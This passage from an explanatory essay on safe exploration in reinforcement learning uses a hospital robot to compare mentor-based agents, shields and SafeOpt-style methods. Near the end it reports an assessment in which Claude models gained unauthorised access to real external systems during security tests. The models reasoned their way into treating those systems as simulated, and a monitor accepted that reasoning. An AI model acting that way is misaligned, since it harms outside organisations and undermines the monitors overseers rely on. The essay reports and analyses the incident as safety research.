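With one dimension and a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8 and each bin is 0.01 wide, which makes roughly 2,760 bins.

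For each bin $B$, the algorithm records the number of commitments $k$ and their average reward $\hat\mu_B$. It abstains in that bin permanently as soon as

$$\hat\mu_B + \gamma(k) + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$$

The margin $\gamma(k)$ allows for noise in the rewards and shrinks as $k$ grows. The last term allows for differences between situations in the same bin. A negative sum shows that committing in that bin does harm. In a bin the agent has never tried, the margin is infinite, so the agent commits. The algorithm is therefore pessimistic outside the region and optimistic inside it, where it treats every bin as worth trying until the sum turns negative.

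If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, expected regret is at most a constant multiple of the sum of two terms, $A + B$, where

$$A = T^{1-1/(n+2)}\,(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(L+\sigma^2), \qquad B = p\,T$$

The first term is the regret from learning inside the region. It grows with $L$ and with the noise level $\sigma$. The power of $T$ reflects a tradeoff in bin width, since narrower bins mean more bins to test and wider ones mix good situations with bad. The logarithm appears because the region grows with $T$. The power is 2/3 in one dimension and 11/12 in ten, so average regret falls very slowly when the agent needs many numbers to describe a situation.

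In the second term, $p$ is the probability that a situation falls outside the region, where the agent abstains and misses a reward of at most 1 each time. This term is negligible for long deployments when distances follow a bell curve, but it can dominate when unfamiliar situations are common. For example, if the probability of exceeding a distance $R$ falls only as $1/R$, about 7% of a million rounds are outside a radius of 13.8.

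Both terms grow more slowly than $T$ for any fixed distribution, so average regret goes to zero, but a million rounds is still too few for the bound to be useful. In one dimension, with $L$, $\sigma$ and the unknown constant all set to 1, the first term is then about 3.8 million, while an agent that always abstained could lose at most one million. The bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about half a billion rounds.

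Liaw and Plaut also ran simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, and the results look better than the bound. They used two distributions, one where very unfamiliar situations were rare and one where they were fairly common. The existing policy either worked everywhere or lost one unit of reward for each unit of distance. Their algorithm did well in all four combinations, while a standard bandit algorithm did badly only when unfamiliar situations were both common and harmful. The data were artificial and one-dimensional, so the results illustrate the theory but don't show how well the method would work on a robot.

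### The mistakes the algorithm accepts

The algorithm still makes harmful mistakes inside the trusted region, because it has to see bad results before it stops. Suppose again that $L$ and the noise level are both 1 and that there are a million rounds. Under the proof's bound, with the usual constant for this kind of noise, the algorithm can commit up to about 460 times in a bin where each commitment loses one unit on average, and about three times in a bin where each loses 13. No commitment can lose more than about 13.8 units on average. An agent that plays a game or manages a warehouse can survive such losses.

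But the radius doesn't depend on $L$. If $L$ were 10,000, a situation at a distance of 10 could carry a penalty of almost 100,000 units, as much as a collision with a patient, and the algorithm could still try it. The designer has to know how fast rewards can change to know what the region contains. The algorithm also needs $L$ and the noise level to decide when a bin is harmful. It needs the number of rounds too, although the standard technique of restarting with longer and longer periods removes that requirement.

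The radius does depend on the length of the deployment. It is 9.2 for 10,000 choices and 13.8 for a million, so a robot deployed for longer explores more dangerous situations. This makes sense if later rewards can make up for early losses. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is permanently irreparable, because any loss becomes small relative to a large enough $T$. But a patient gains nothing from the robot's extra years of deliveries, so for harm to patients, the hospital should set the radius based on the risk it will accept, regardless of $T$.

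Even with a better radius, the agent never learns whether situations outside it are safe. Liaw and Plaut suggest that good results in one bin could justify extending the region around it, but their algorithm doesn't do this.

### A mentor who explores

Cohen and colleagues responded to their theorem with an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee assigns probabilities to many possible environments and many possible mentor policies. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it does what it currently expects to bring the most reward.

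Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality but, unlike asymptotic optimality, doesn't doom the agent.

An approximate version of Mentee ran on a grid of 100 cells, about a fifth of which held traps that carried a penalty of 30 units per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor did. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps.

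Mentee is safe only while exploring. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may misjudge a situation the mentor never visited and destroy itself. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) addresses this gap with an agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty indicates that pursuing reward is risky. The paper proves that the agent's own reward-seeking policy will not trigger any given simple event, meaning one that a short program could describe, before a mentor has done so. If no mentor had ever driven the hospital robot down the stairs, the robot would not be the first to do it. The agent's regret relative to the best mentor also grows more slowly than the number of steps. But the agent reasons over every computable environment, which no real computer can do, and the paper leaves practical approximations to future work.

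### Why a few questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues dropped this kind of reasoning about all possible environments in their 2024 paper. Their agent tries to maximise the product score, its chance of getting through the whole period. In each round it can act on its own or ask the mentor, who answers before the agent has to act. It never observes how dangerous its actions were, since in real life people see only whether an accident happened. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

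An answer is useful later only if it carries over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. They assume that

$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

In words, borrowing the mentor's answer from a situation $x'$ adds at most $L$ times the distance to the risk.

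Even with this assumption, an agent that asks too seldom can face near-certain catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues construct a case in which a single number between 0 and 1 describes the situation, and divide that range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the greatest risk in the middle of the section and none at its edges. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe there, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking for help in one.

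Suppose there are 100 sections, 10,000 rounds and an $L$ of 1, and the agent asks ten questions. It never gets an answer for at least 90 of the sections, and there it acts wrongly about half the time, which makes about 4,500 wrong actions. A wrong action has an average 1 in 400 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of getting through the deployment without one, while the mentor would have done so with certainty.

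With one section for each of the 10,000 rounds, each wrong action would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would survive more than 60% of the time. Plaut and colleagues therefore choose a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds. They prove that if questions become an ever smaller share of the rounds, the worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly meets a catastrophe that the mentor would avoid.

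### When both regret and questions can shrink

The bad case requires a mentor with very complicated behaviour, decided by a separate coin toss for every section. Real mentors are more consistent. A nurse, for example, might take the short cut whenever the corridor is wider than some fixed width. Once the robot has seen the nurse take it in a 2-metre-wide corridor and refuse it in a 1.5-metre-wide one, it is unsure only about the widths in between.

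A standard measure of such complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which a set of policies includes every possible combination of answers. If there are two actions and each policy accepts only corridors of at least some minimum width, the VC dimension is 1, because policies can differ on any single corridor but none accepts the narrower of two corridors and refuses the wider. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the share of rounds with questions can both go to zero if the agent knows a set of policies that contains the mentor's, that set has a finite VC dimension, and situations don't cluster too tightly in one place. If an adversary can choose every situation exactly, the proof requires a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite.

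Their algorithm combines two methods. To limit the number of mistakes, the agent gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random intervals, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. To limit the harm of each mistake, the agent checks a policy's proposal before following it. It finds the nearest situation in which it has seen the mentor take the same action, and asks for help if that situation is too far away. The agent therefore follows a proposal without asking only if the mentor took the same action in a nearby situation.

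With one dimension and a million rounds, the algorithm asks at random in a tenth of the rounds, and also whenever the nearest matching answer is more than 0.0001 away. If constant and logarithmic factors are left out, it makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk when $L$ is 1, for a total of about 1%. More dimensions make this much harder:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Extra chance of catastrophe | Share of rounds with a question |
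|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

The table leaves out the same factors, so it shows how the guarantee weakens, not what would happen in a real building. A robot that needs ten numbers to describe a corridor would ask for help most of the time and still have a very weak guarantee.

### How many questions a hospital would need

For situations described by one number, Plaut and colleagues give a simpler algorithm with exact constants. It divides the range into short buckets and asks once in each. It repeats that answer for later situations in the same bucket, and if a bucket gets heavy use, the algorithm splits it in half and asks again in any half that has no answer yet. If the mentor's policy has at most $K$ stretches with the same action throughout, and the initial buckets have length $1/g$, the guarantees are

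$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2LKT}{g^2}, \qquad \text{questions} \le (D+4)\,g$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two most different situations the agent meets.

Suppose the hospital measures corridor width on a scale from 0 to 1, so that $D$ is 1, and the nurse switches from waiting to taking the short cut at a single width, so that $K$ is 2. The nurse's own risk over the 10,000 choices is 0.4%, which leaves 0.6% of the hospital's 1% budget for the learner. If $L$ is 1, $g$ has to be about 2,582 and the limit on questions is 12,910. That is more than the number of choices, so the guarantee would allow the robot to ask every time.

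If borrowing an answer from the opposite end of the scale adds at most 1 in 1,000 to the risk, $L$ is 0.001. Then $g$ can be 82, and 410 questions, about 4% of the choices, are enough. The algorithm doesn't need $L$ as an input, but the hospital can't choose $g$ for a given risk budget without knowing how quickly the danger can change.

A longer deployment also reduces the share of choices that require a question, because the number of questions needed grows only with the square root of the number of choices. With $L$ at 1 and a million choices, the limit is about 129,000 questions, or 13% of choices. However, the nurse's own risk would be far higher over that period, and the hospital would need a new budget.

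All of this depends on local generalisation. Without it, a single mistake can make catastrophe certain, however similar the situation is to one the mentor has already handled. Suppose the short cut is safe at all widths except those in one narrow range. A robot that asks only occasionally will probably never ask about that range, and will eventually take the short cut at one of those widths. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalisation, worst-case regret again approaches 1, even when the mentor's policy is very simple and situations are spread evenly over the whole scale.

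### When actions decide what comes next

The 2024 model measures only safety, and it compares the agent with the mentor in the same sequence of situations. A delivery robot also has to deliver things, and its route determines where it is next. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues accounts for both reward and the effect of actions on later situations. Some of the agent's moves are irreversible, and it never returns to the start. Regret compares its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, in the situations the mentor's own choices led to. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, regret now includes the difference in reward at every later step.

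The proof starts with an ordinary learner that gets the correct answer after every round, and converts it into one that gets answers only when it asks, which it does at random intervals. It then adds the familiarity test, so that the agent also asks whenever the nearest matching answer is too far away. The resulting algorithm avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does.

The final stage needs no change to the algorithm. Because the agent never observes the danger of its actions, its safety guarantee holds for every definition of danger that satisfies local generalisation. One such definition can describe the chance of ending up somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone. The agent therefore stays close to the situations the mentor would have reached and mostly acts as the mentor would in them. Over $T$ steps, the reward it loses is at most $T+1$ times the bound on its total extra risk.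 The safety guarantee ensures that this total shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, so average regret does too.

Lost reward and questions both grow in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. With one dimension and a million steps, this is about 32,000 of each. With ten dimensions it is more than 530,000, so the agent would ask about half the time. Plaut and colleagues describe the result as apparently the first of its kind for environments with irreversible moves and infinitely many states. They also call the algorithm unready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computing to prepare the list of candidate policies.

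Earlier work assumed a finite number of states, which lets an agent eventually ask about all of them. In one of those results, by Kosoy in 2019, the agent can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The 2025 result guarantees only that the agent comes close to the mentor's performance, so a hospital whose nurses always take the long way round would get a robot that does the same.

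### What the assumptions demand

| Method | What the agent does when unsure | What it must have | What shrinks to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw and Plaut | Abstains | A harmless fallback, and a known limit on how fast rewards change | Average regret |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Asks | Answers that carry over to similar situations, and a mentor with a learnable policy | Extra chance of catastrophe, and share of rounds with questions |
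| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Asks | The same, including for where actions lead | Average lost reward, and share of steps with questions |
| Cohen and colleagues, Mentee | Hands over | Hypotheses that include the true environment and the mentor's policy | Any long-run shortfall from the mentor, and chance of handing over |

A harmless fallback is the easiest of these to provide, and a hospital can often check it in advance. But Liaw and Plaut's guarantee assumes that abstaining is worth zero, so it doesn't apply to an urgent delivery of adrenaline. Other methods that rely on a fallback assume that each step can do only limited harm and that the fallback meets the safety requirement by a known margin. The agent can then use some of that margin to explore. This works for a limit on average energy use, but not for a ban on collisions with patients, which leaves no margin.

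Similarity is harder to check. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray, which should carry about the same risk of cancer at 3 millimetres as at 3.1. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the two spots would not be similar, and a good measure of distance would have to place them far apart. The hospital robot has the same difficulty with a wet floor that looks dry on camera. It would treat the corridor as familiar and reuse an answer from a day when the floor was dry and it could stop in half a metre. The mentor algorithms need a perfect measure of the distance to the nearest situation the mentor has already answered for. That is less than a complete map of which situations resemble which, but nobody knows how to build such a measure for a general robot.

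The mentor must also be competent, since a robot that does nearly as well as a careless nurse is about as dangerous. Even a careful mentor may not be enough over a long deployment. A nurse with a 1 in a million chance of an accident at each choice has only a 37% chance of making a million choices without one.

To veto a dangerous proposal from the robot, a nurse has to recognise the danger. Cohen and colleagues think vetoing is better than steering when the overseer can do this, since it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But some dangerous plans are so complicated or unfamiliar that a person would never carry them out and would not recognise them as dangerous either. A nurse who was only judging proposals might let such a plan through, but would avoid it when steering the robot, without ever thinking of it.

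In all these models the mentor responds at once. A real nurse may take half a minute to reach a screen, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 30 metres in that time. The robot has to stop while it waits, so asking for help also requires a fallback that stays safe until the answer arrives. Answering questions also takes working time, as labelling for the Atari blockers did, and a nurse who supervises ten robots may have several waiting at once. For urgent deliveries, the robot should ask about the route before it leaves the pharmacy, while someone else can still carry the drug.

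## Loosening the veto as evidence accumulates

A hospital that starts with a strict gate will want to relax it later, but the gate blocks the actions that would supply the most direct evidence that relaxing it is safe.

### How a veto keeps itself in place

Suppose the robot has to make an emergency stop on 10% of its passes through some corridors, and the hospital accepts a rate of up to 20%. The gate counts the stops in the first five passes through each corridor and closes it if the rate is above 20%. About 8% of these acceptable corridors will be closed because, by bad luck, they have two or more stops in five passes. The robot never makes a sixth pass through them, so their recorded rates stay at 40% or higher and they stay closed.

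The opposite error corrects itself. More than half of the corridors with a true rate of 30% would pass the same test, but the robot keeps using them, and the later stops reveal the problem.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. A cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids all stoves never finds out that most of them are cold. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the effect persists even if the learner tries a disappointing option less often instead of abandoning it. In one example, learners try an option worth zero on average twice, then ten more times if the first results were good but only once more if they were bad. About 59% of them end up with a negative average. Learners who weigh all their evidence by Bayes' rule are right on average, but under standard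 assumptions most of them still underestimate the option.

The bias fades as samples accumulate, and it doesn't arise if the learner fixes the number of samples in advance. The hospital could therefore commit to 50 trial passes through every corridor, whatever happens in the first five. That is reasonable only where an emergency stop is the worst likely result.

### From counts to intervals

Brorholt and colleagues' adaptive shield revises its veto automatically. Their program counts how often each action has led to each next state, estimates probabilities from the counts, and uses those probabilities to compute a shield. The agent's actions under that shield then add to the counts. By default, the program recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

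The estimates are usually intervals. In one example, an action's risk of reaching an unsafe state is between 10% and 30%, and the application allows up to 20%. A pessimistic shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower end and allows it.

One of their methods produces exactly this interval from 40 attempts with five bad outcomes. If the interval starts out covering almost everything from 0 to 1, then after $D$ bad outcomes in $N$ attempts it is

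$$\left[\frac{D}{N+10},\ \frac{D+10}{N+10}\right]$$

The formula adds ten imaginary attempts to the real ones. The lower end comes from counting all ten as having gone well, and the upper end from counting all ten as having gone badly. Another of their methods gives a single estimate. For an action with two possible outcomes, it works like adding nine imaginary attempts with each outcome.

| Attempts | Bad outcomes | Single estimate | Interval | Pessimistic shield | Optimistic shield |
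|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% to 100% | Blocks | Allows |
| 40 | 5 | 24% | 10% to 30% | Blocks | Allows |
| 190 | 24 | 16% | 12% to 17% | Allows | Allows |

After 190 attempts, even the pessimistic shield allows the action. But if the shield blocks the action from the beginning, the agent never attempts it, so the evidence stays at the table's first row.

Neither of these methods guarantees that the true risk is within its estimate. A third method does, with a chosen probability, by using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. Its margin on either side of the estimate is

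$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

where $\delta_T$ is the accepted chance of error for one transition. With $\delta_T$ at 5%, the margin after 190 attempts is still about 10 percentage points, so a pessimistic shield would go on blocking the action. A model with many uncertain transitions has to divide its total chance of error among them, which makes every margin wider. In the experiments, this method sometimes never became precise enough to be useful.

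Brorholt and colleagues point out that a shield doesn't distinguish actions known to be dangerous from those that are merely unfamiliar. The intervals show the difference, so the hospital should record them with each veto. If the limit is 20%, an interval of 25% to 35% is a reason to keep the veto, while an interval of 10% to 30% is a reason to look for more evidence.

Narrowing an interval loosens the shield without changing how much risk the hospital accepts. Raising the threshold also lets more actions through, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes an early shield whose strictness could be changed while the agent was running. But a higher threshold exposes patients to more risk without new evidence that the robot is safer.

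### What looking further ahead costs

Brorholt and colleagues tested the adaptive shield in five simulated environments. An aircraft had to avoid another plane, an ant had to get past a predator, and a third agent had to reach its goals without falling into sinkholes. In the crossroads task, the agent chose between two roads, and in the gravity task, it collected checkpoints near a gravity well. The researchers compared 21 configurations, running each 100 times. The normal threshold was a 5% risk over the next 100 steps.

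In most environments, agents committed about as many safety violations during training with the adaptive shield as with a shield computed from the true probabilities. The lookahead horizon mattered a great deal in two of the environments. The table shows the final policy's average reward and its share of unsafe episodes.

| Steps of lookahead | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe |
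|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

In the gravity task, the longer the horizon, the more reward the agent loses for each further gain in safety. Extending the horizon from 6 steps to 50 cut the share of unsafe episodes by 34 percentage points and lowered reward by about 5 units. Extending it from 100 to 200 cut the share by only 2.5 points and lowered reward by 7 units.

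The crossroads task has no such gradual trade-off. The agent commits to a road at the start and follows it for 100 steps. Looking 75 steps ahead protected it no better than looking six steps ahead, and it chose the safe road only when its horizon was as long as the road. A designer who tried 6, 50 and 75 steps could easily conclude that the horizon made no difference.

Part of the lost reward comes from not knowing the probabilities. In the gravity task, an agent using a shield with the true probabilities earned a reward of 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. With the adaptive shield and the same default settings, the agent was about as safe but earned only 8.27. More data could in principle recover much of this difference, but not the reward lost by avoiding real danger.

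No single update interval worked best. When the program recomputed the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, unsafe episodes in the gravity task fell from 8.2% to zero, but the reward fell from 12.92 to −2.32. In the aircraft task, more frequent updates raised unsafe episodes from 7.0% to 12.9%. Reward also tended to drop just after the first update, because the agent had learned under a different shield. The hospital should expect a similar drop whenever it changes the gate, and the drop wouldn't prove that the change was wrong.

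### Why pessimism was not always safer

In the aircraft task, pessimistic shields did not reliably produce safer policies than optimistic ones. Suppose the agent knows one route well and estimates its risk at 7% to 9%. It has hardly tried a second route, so it estimates that risk at 1% to 40%, though the true figure is 3%. With a threshold of 5%, neither route is acceptable under a pessimistic shield, which falls back on the one with the lower worst case, the familiar route at 9%. An optimistic shield blocks the familiar route and allows the second, so the agent can discover that the second is safer.

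In the researchers' results, the agent's first tolerable route looked safer than less explored states, and the shield then kept the agent on it. The aircraft shield used its fallback rule most of the time, partly because the other plane moved at random and its behaviour took more data to learn.

A pessimistic estimate protects against an unfamiliar action only when the alternative is safe. Blocking an unfamiliar route is cautious if the hospital robot can wait in an empty corridor instead. But if the robot has to take one of two routes, the familiar one may also be dangerous, and the hospital may just have more data on its dangers. The hospital should then find out more about the unfamiliar route before relying on the familiar one.

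### Letting random exploration ignore the shield

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent explore outside the shield. At each step, it has a 5% chance of picking at random from all its actions, including those the shield would block. When they restricted the random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in the ant and gravity tasks the restriction kept the agent from finding better ones.

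A 5% exploration rate produces an average of five unchecked actions per 100 steps, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

Over the hospital robot's 10,000 choices, that makes about 500 unchecked actions. If two of its five options at each junction are dangerous, about 200 of those actions will be dangerous. If each of these has a 1 in 1,000 risk of collision, the chance of at least one collision is about 18%, while the budget for everything the robot does is 1%.

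This is acceptable in a simulator, and perhaps in a storeroom where the worst outcome is a dented trolley. It is unacceptable wherever a single action can do irreparable harm, because the gate lets one action in twenty through unexamined. Brorholt and colleagues accept that some violations may be unavoidable when an agent learns outside a simulator, but the hospital cannot accept that for collisions with patients.

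Exploration could instead draw on the reserve for trial runs described earlier, though a single trial with a risk of 1 in 1,000 would use it all. The trials should go to actions whose intervals contain the threshold, and for each trial the gate should deduct the upper end of the action's interval from the reserve. Brorholt and colleagues suggest replacing the uniformly random choice with one that favours poorly explored states and actions.

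They also suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it over time. An agent may learn faster this way, but the approach has the same drawback as using most of a risk budget early.

### How much evidence a rare harm requires

The limits in these experiments were a few per cent, which a few hundred attempts can test. The hospital's threshold for patients is 1 in 100,000. If the robot makes $N$ passes without a collision, the highest risk consistent with that record at 95% confidence is about $3/N$. The hospital would therefore need 300,000 safe passes to confirm directly that the robot meets the threshold, 30 times as many as the robot makes in its whole deployment.

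A shield can need less evidence because it multiplies the probabilities of separate steps. A collision at the side room happens only if a patient steps out and the robot then fails to stop. A camera can watch the door during 1,000 passes by hospital staff, and engineers can push a padded dummy into the robot's path 1,000 times. If no patient steps out and the robot always stops, each probability is below about 0.3%. The product of those two limits is about 1 in 111,000, just under the threshold.

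Two bounds at 95% confidence are still too weak for a 1% risk budget, because there is up to a 10% chance that at least one is wrong. Raising the confidence of each to 99.9% takes about 2,300 observations of each kind, which is far easier to get than 300,000 passes.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this kind of reasoning with a proof. Its method estimates an interval for the probability of every transition, with a chosen confidence, and computes a shield from those intervals. The proof shows that the shield is sound for the real environment, whose probabilities are unknown. The paper also notes that, without further assumptions, no number of observations can prove that a transition never happens, so observations alone can't justify every loosening of the veto. Even if the robot has passed a wall 10,000 times, the hospital still has to check the building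 plans to rule out a hidden door.

The dummy test's results also apply only to the conditions tested. If the floor was dry on all 1,000 runs, they support a looser veto only on dry floors.

### Widening a known safe set

A designer can loosen a veto in small steps by using quantities that give a warning before anything goes wrong. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) developed one such method, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It starts from settings already known to be safe and measures how well they work. It then uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose margin of error grows with distance from the data, to predict the results of nearby settings.

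*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which applies the approach to mobile networks, describes the cycle. The algorithm adds a setting to the safe set when a cautious estimate of its safety is above the limit. Within that set, it picks settings that might be the best and settings whose results might enlarge the set. It tries the most uncertain of these, updates the model and repeats.

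The hospital could set the robot's speed this way. Suppose the robot can see half a metre ahead and has to stop within that distance. The safety margin is the distance left over after it stops, and engineers know that each extra 0.1 metres per second reduces the margin by at most 0.1 metres. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot stops with 0.375 metres to spare, so 0.875 metres per second must also be safe. A test at that speed leaves a margin of about 0.117 metres, so the limit can rise to 0.992. The next test raises it to almost 1 metre per second, the highest speed at which the robot can stop in time, and no test exceeds that speed. If the measurements were noisy, the steps would have to be smaller.

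This works because the hospital can see the margin shrinking before it runs out. If the hospital recorded only collisions, every safe speed would look the same.

Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt converges to the best option it can reach without breaking the safety limit, which may not be the best safe option. If a safe, quick corridor lies beyond a dangerous one, the robot will never reach it by small steps. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a doctor can raise a setting gradually and watch the patient.

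Recent successors still require a safe starting point. The safety proof in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) assumes that someone supplies at least one safe setting. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adds conditions for agents that move around. A new state must be safe in itself, and the agent must be able to reach it from the known safe set and return without passing through danger, which rules out a harmless dead end where the agent can't turn round.

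*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a version of SafeOpt that adjusts how cautious it is based on how often it breaches the safety limit. With a 1% target, one breach tightens the method 99 times as much as a safe result loosens it. This corrects a badly calibrated model, but it needs breaches to do so, and its long-run target is one breach in every 100 trials. The method would suit a limit on patient discomfort much better than a limit on collisions.

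### Emergency stops and a separate safety agent

A designer can also begin with a small permitted area and enlarge it. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, recorded which states an expert visits and ended the learner's episode whenever it left them. If the expert never visits the excluded states, the best policy inside the permitted area is at least as good as the expert's. If the expert sometimes does, the loss is at most

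$$H \sum_{s\ \text{excluded}} h(s)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $h(s)$ is the chance that the expert visits state $s$ during an episode, and each step earns at most 1 unit. With 200 steps and visiting chances that add up to 1%, the learner gives up at most 2 units out of a possible 200.

On a simulated frozen lake, Ainsworth and colleagues excluded the half of the states that an expert visited least. The agent learned much faster, and its final performance was only slightly worse. In one test, ten recordings of the expert were enough to determine which states to exclude. The researchers propose enlarging the set of permitted states over time, and a policy learned within that set can serve as the starting point for learning in the full environment.

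The hospital could start by allowing the robot only on the routes its porters already take, then add one corridor at a time. But an emergency stop acts only after the robot has crossed the boundary, so the boundary has to leave room for it to brake.

*DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023) gives the veto to a second learning agent. This safety agent sees what the task agent proposes and can take control, but it incurs a fixed penalty each time. The penalty discourages it from intervening where intervention makes no difference. If a collision carries a penalty of 100,000 and an intervention carries a penalty of 1, taking over is worthwhile only when it lowers the risk of collision by more than 1 in 100,000, which is almost exactly the hospital's break-even threshold. The safety agent makes no random moves while it is in control.

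The combination did better than several standard methods in simulations of a moon landing and a frozen lake, with lower safety penalties during training. But the safety agent starts without knowing which states are unsafe and learns from the violations it is supposed to prevent, so it would have to do that learning in a simulator. There is also little to stop a learned safety agent from loosening the veto too far if violations become so rare that it forgets them, as the Atari agents did.

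### Exploring in a simulator

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine free exploration in a simulator with caution in reality. Their method, SOOPER, needs a policy that is safe but not very good. It also learns a model of the environment from real experience and uses that model as a simulator, where the agent may try anything. In reality, the agent follows its new policy only while

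$$\text{harm so far} + \text{cautious estimate of harm to come} < d$$

where $d$ is the permitted total and later harm counts for less. The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and follows the safe policy from then on, and it includes a surcharge for everything the model is unsure about. If the sum reaches the limit, the safe policy takes over.

Suppose the limit is ten light bumps into furniture per shift, and the robot has already had four. The cautious estimate for a narrow passage is seven more, so the safe policy takes over. A month later the model is more precise and the estimate for the same passage has fallen to five, so a robot that has had four bumps may go through. The veto has loosened only because the estimate includes a smaller margin for uncertainty, and the limit is still ten.

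The simulator also trains the agent to rely less on its safe policy. A simulated run ends wherever the safe policy would have taken over, and the agent is credited only with the reward that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore gains more by finding routes that never trigger the takeover. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations leads it to collect the data that would let the gate allow more actions.

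Wendl and colleagues prove that the method stays within its safety limit with high probability throughout learning and that average regret shrinks towards zero. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. Over five training runs, the car came to earn about twice as much reward as the original safe policy and stayed within the limit throughout. This is unusually good evidence, since most other methods in this section have been tested mainly in simulation. However, the limit applies to average total harm, so it is better suited to minor harms such as bumps than to deaths. The theory also assumes that the agent starts afresh after each run and that the designer knows how abruptly the environment can change. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular dangerous states, and learning without resets, to future work.

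All of this depends on the simulator being separate from the world. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

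The models had evidence that the systems were real but handled it badly. One spent a long time checking and concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet, though it stopped when it finally recognised its mistake. Another repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When the researchers reran parts of that episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

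An agent's belief that it is in a simulator is therefore a poor reason to relax a veto. Checking the agent's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem either, because one of Anthropic's monitors accepted the model's account that nothing was real and would have missed the most serious incident. Before the hospital lets its robot's software explore freely, an engineer should disconnect it from the motors and the ward network and confirm from outside that no command gets through. The gate should keep blocking any attempt to reach a system outside the simulator, wherever the software believes it is.

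## Testing a veto and recognising its failures

Because a year without a collision is such weak evidence that the gate works, the hospital has to measure more than collisions.

### What to measure

A proposal is dangerous if its real risk is above the threshold. The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous proposals the gate allows, and the *false-veto rate* is the share of safe proposals it blocks. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when dangerous proposals are rare. If 1 proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, a gate that never blocks anything is 99.99% accurate.

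Most misses do no harm. If each dangerous shortcut carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a collision, the gate lets through about 1,000 of them for every patient hurt. The hospital can find misses much sooner by having someone inspect a random sample of the shortcuts the gate allowed, and by counting near misses such as emergency stops. To estimate false vetoes, it needs a separate sample of blocked proposals, which an engineer can replay in a simulator.

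Inspectors will sometimes disagree about what is dangerous. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes and judge 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. An error rate therefore means little unless the hospital also records who labelled the examples and by what rule.

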